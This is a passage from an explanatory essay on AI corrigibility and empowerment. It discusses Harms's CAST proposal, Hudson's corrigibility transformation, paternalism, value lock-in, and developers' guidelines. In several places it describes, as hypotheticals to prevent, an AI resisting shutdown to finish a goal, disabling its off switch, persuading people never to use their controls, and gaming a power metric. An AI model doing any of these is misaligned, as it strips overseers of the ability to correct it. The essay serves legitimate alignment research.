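An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and doesn't manipulate them to avoid this. Turner sees corrigibility as a way to achieve non-obstruction, because people can stop a corrigible AI from working against their goals, whatever those goals are.

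Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. The AI that Potham and Harms propose has this single goal and would empower designated people to control it. Harms's overview, *0. CAST*, argues that it is probably a bad idea to train an AI to be corrigible as one of many desirable properties. An AI that also has the goal of curing a disease has a reason to resist shutdown until it has found the cure.

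Harms defines corrigibility in terms of empowerment but doesn't treat them as the same thing. In *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, Harms (2024) says he is still confused about whether empowerment really captures the idea. One difference is the purpose of the power. An AI that maximised a patron's general power might stop her from giving her money to an opera company, while a corrigible AI would help her if she told it to, after pointing out any problem she might have missed.

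Harms also wants people to be able to correct the AI *freely*, without the AI steering their decisions. A person may have all the controls they need to correct an AI, but the AI may already have persuaded them never to use them. A measure of what the person could do with those controls would miss this persuasion.

Harms's attempt at a formula shows how hard this is to measure. He scored a person's power by taking how well things went, according to a given set of values, when the person acted on those values, and subtracting how well things went, by the same values, when the person acted on different ones. He later realised that an AI could get a high score by obeying people when their actions didn't match their real values and making the world terrible when they did. Since people's actions usually reflect their values, the AI would usually make the world terrible. Harms withdrew the formula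 but still supports corrigibility as a target. In an interview with Wilbin, recorded in October 2025, he noted that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

Other research tries to make an AI accept correction without making this its only goal. Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it doesn't encourage the AI to avoid proper updates or shutdown. His method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates. The AI then gains nothing by disabling its off switch, because the score assumes that nobody changes its goal or stops it. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a later version of the work, reports tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models that write code. The systems accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when no updates came. The method removes a reason to resist correction, but doesn't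 by itself give the AI a reason to increase people's control.

### What is an ability for?

Another objection applies to every use of empowerment, including as a constraint. An ability matters because of what it lets someone do or become, so we can't tell which abilities an AI should protect without some judgement about values.

Suppose an AI can help a man who has had a stroke either speak again or use a television with 500 channels. If the possible goals include watching each channel, the television could easily score higher on empowerment. But people want to speak to comfort a child, argue with a doctor or tell a joke. A designer who gives those goals more weight than the channels is judging what matters.

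London and Heidari (2024), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build on Sen's idea of capabilities and ask whether an AI improves people's ability to pursue their life plans while respecting their basic rights. Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call for AI systems to use richer models of people's values instead of relying on their preferences. Heitzig and Potham reply that both approaches require an AI to understand a lot about what things mean to people, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. They prefer a measure based on what can happen and how likely it is. Heitzig also co-authored Lowe's paper, so he evidently thinks both lines of research are worth pursuing.

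As with the lamp colours, designers need to know very little about the man to see that speech matters more than extra channels. They need to know more when he has to choose between a treatment that would improve his speech and one that would improve his violin playing.

### Paternalism and lock-in

Some people oppose richer accounts of value because whoever decides which abilities matter gains authority over everyone else. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares an empowering assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make decisions and flourish instead of prescribing the best outcome. But parents decide which abilities to encourage, and most adults wouldn't want an AI to treat them as children.

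Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* discusses Cass Sunstein's idea of "choice engines", AI systems that steer people towards better decisions but let them choose otherwise. According to the essay, classical liberals defended freedom of choice by arguing that people know their own interests best, and AI undermines this defence if it knows better. An anti-paternalist can answer that people have a right to run their own lives even when someone else would do it better. Carter's claim that freedom is valuable as such supports this answer.

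However, a measure of power may not protect people from this kind of steering. Suppose an employer offers eight pension plans and an AI makes one of them the default. All eight remain available, so empowerment stays at 3 bits. If employees used to choose each plan equally often and 90% now accept the default, effective empowerment for this choice falls from 3 bits to about 0.75. But it would fall by the same amount whether the default was a bad plan or the one most employees would have chosen after a week of research. Goal-attainment power would fall only if the AI predicted that the default would lead people away from plans they wanted.

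Empowerment can also be paternalistic. An AI that stops the founder from giving away her company interferes with her decision as much as one that claims to know what is good for her. An assistant that has correctly learned her goals would let her give it away. Anti-paternalists therefore have a reason to limit what an AI does with its beliefs about people's values, but not necessarily to replace those beliefs with a measure of power.

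Learning people's values also risks lock-in, because an assistant can influence the evidence it learns from. If it infers that someone likes crime novels, it may recommend mostly crime novels and treat the person's reading as confirmation. Unlearning would help, since the assistant would keep suggesting other books. But on a larger scale, powerful AI systems could lock in a whole society's current values by making alternatives harder to discover or pursue.

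Maximising empowerment would lock in less about what people should want, but it would still lock in a preference for having more options. A religious community might consider that preference a mistake. Corrigibility lets people change the AI's goals later, but the people in charge of the AI could then lock in their own values. Whichever approach designers choose, someone has to decide who can change it and how.

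### Developers' guidelines

AI developers have made users' agency one aim among several. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers. Its stated aim is to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, but users can't override its rules against serious harm. In the terms used earlier, autonomy is part of the objective, and the rules about harm are the constraint.

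Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says Claude should respect people's choices, including ones it wouldn't make itself, and support their empowerment by default. It also says Claude should consider users' long-term wellbeing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. It should be more cautious about harm to others. A founder who wanted to give away her company could therefore expect Claude to help, and perhaps to ask whether she had kept enough to live on.

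Both documents rely on the model's judgement about what people want and what is good for them, rather than defining agency as a number of bits. This makes it easier for the model to help someone spend money or retire, but harder to check whether it is supporting people's agency. Under the constitution, Claude should also give high priority to not undermining human oversight, while caring about many other things. Harms's argument for a single target implies that this combination is risky, because any of the other aims could become a reason to resist correction.
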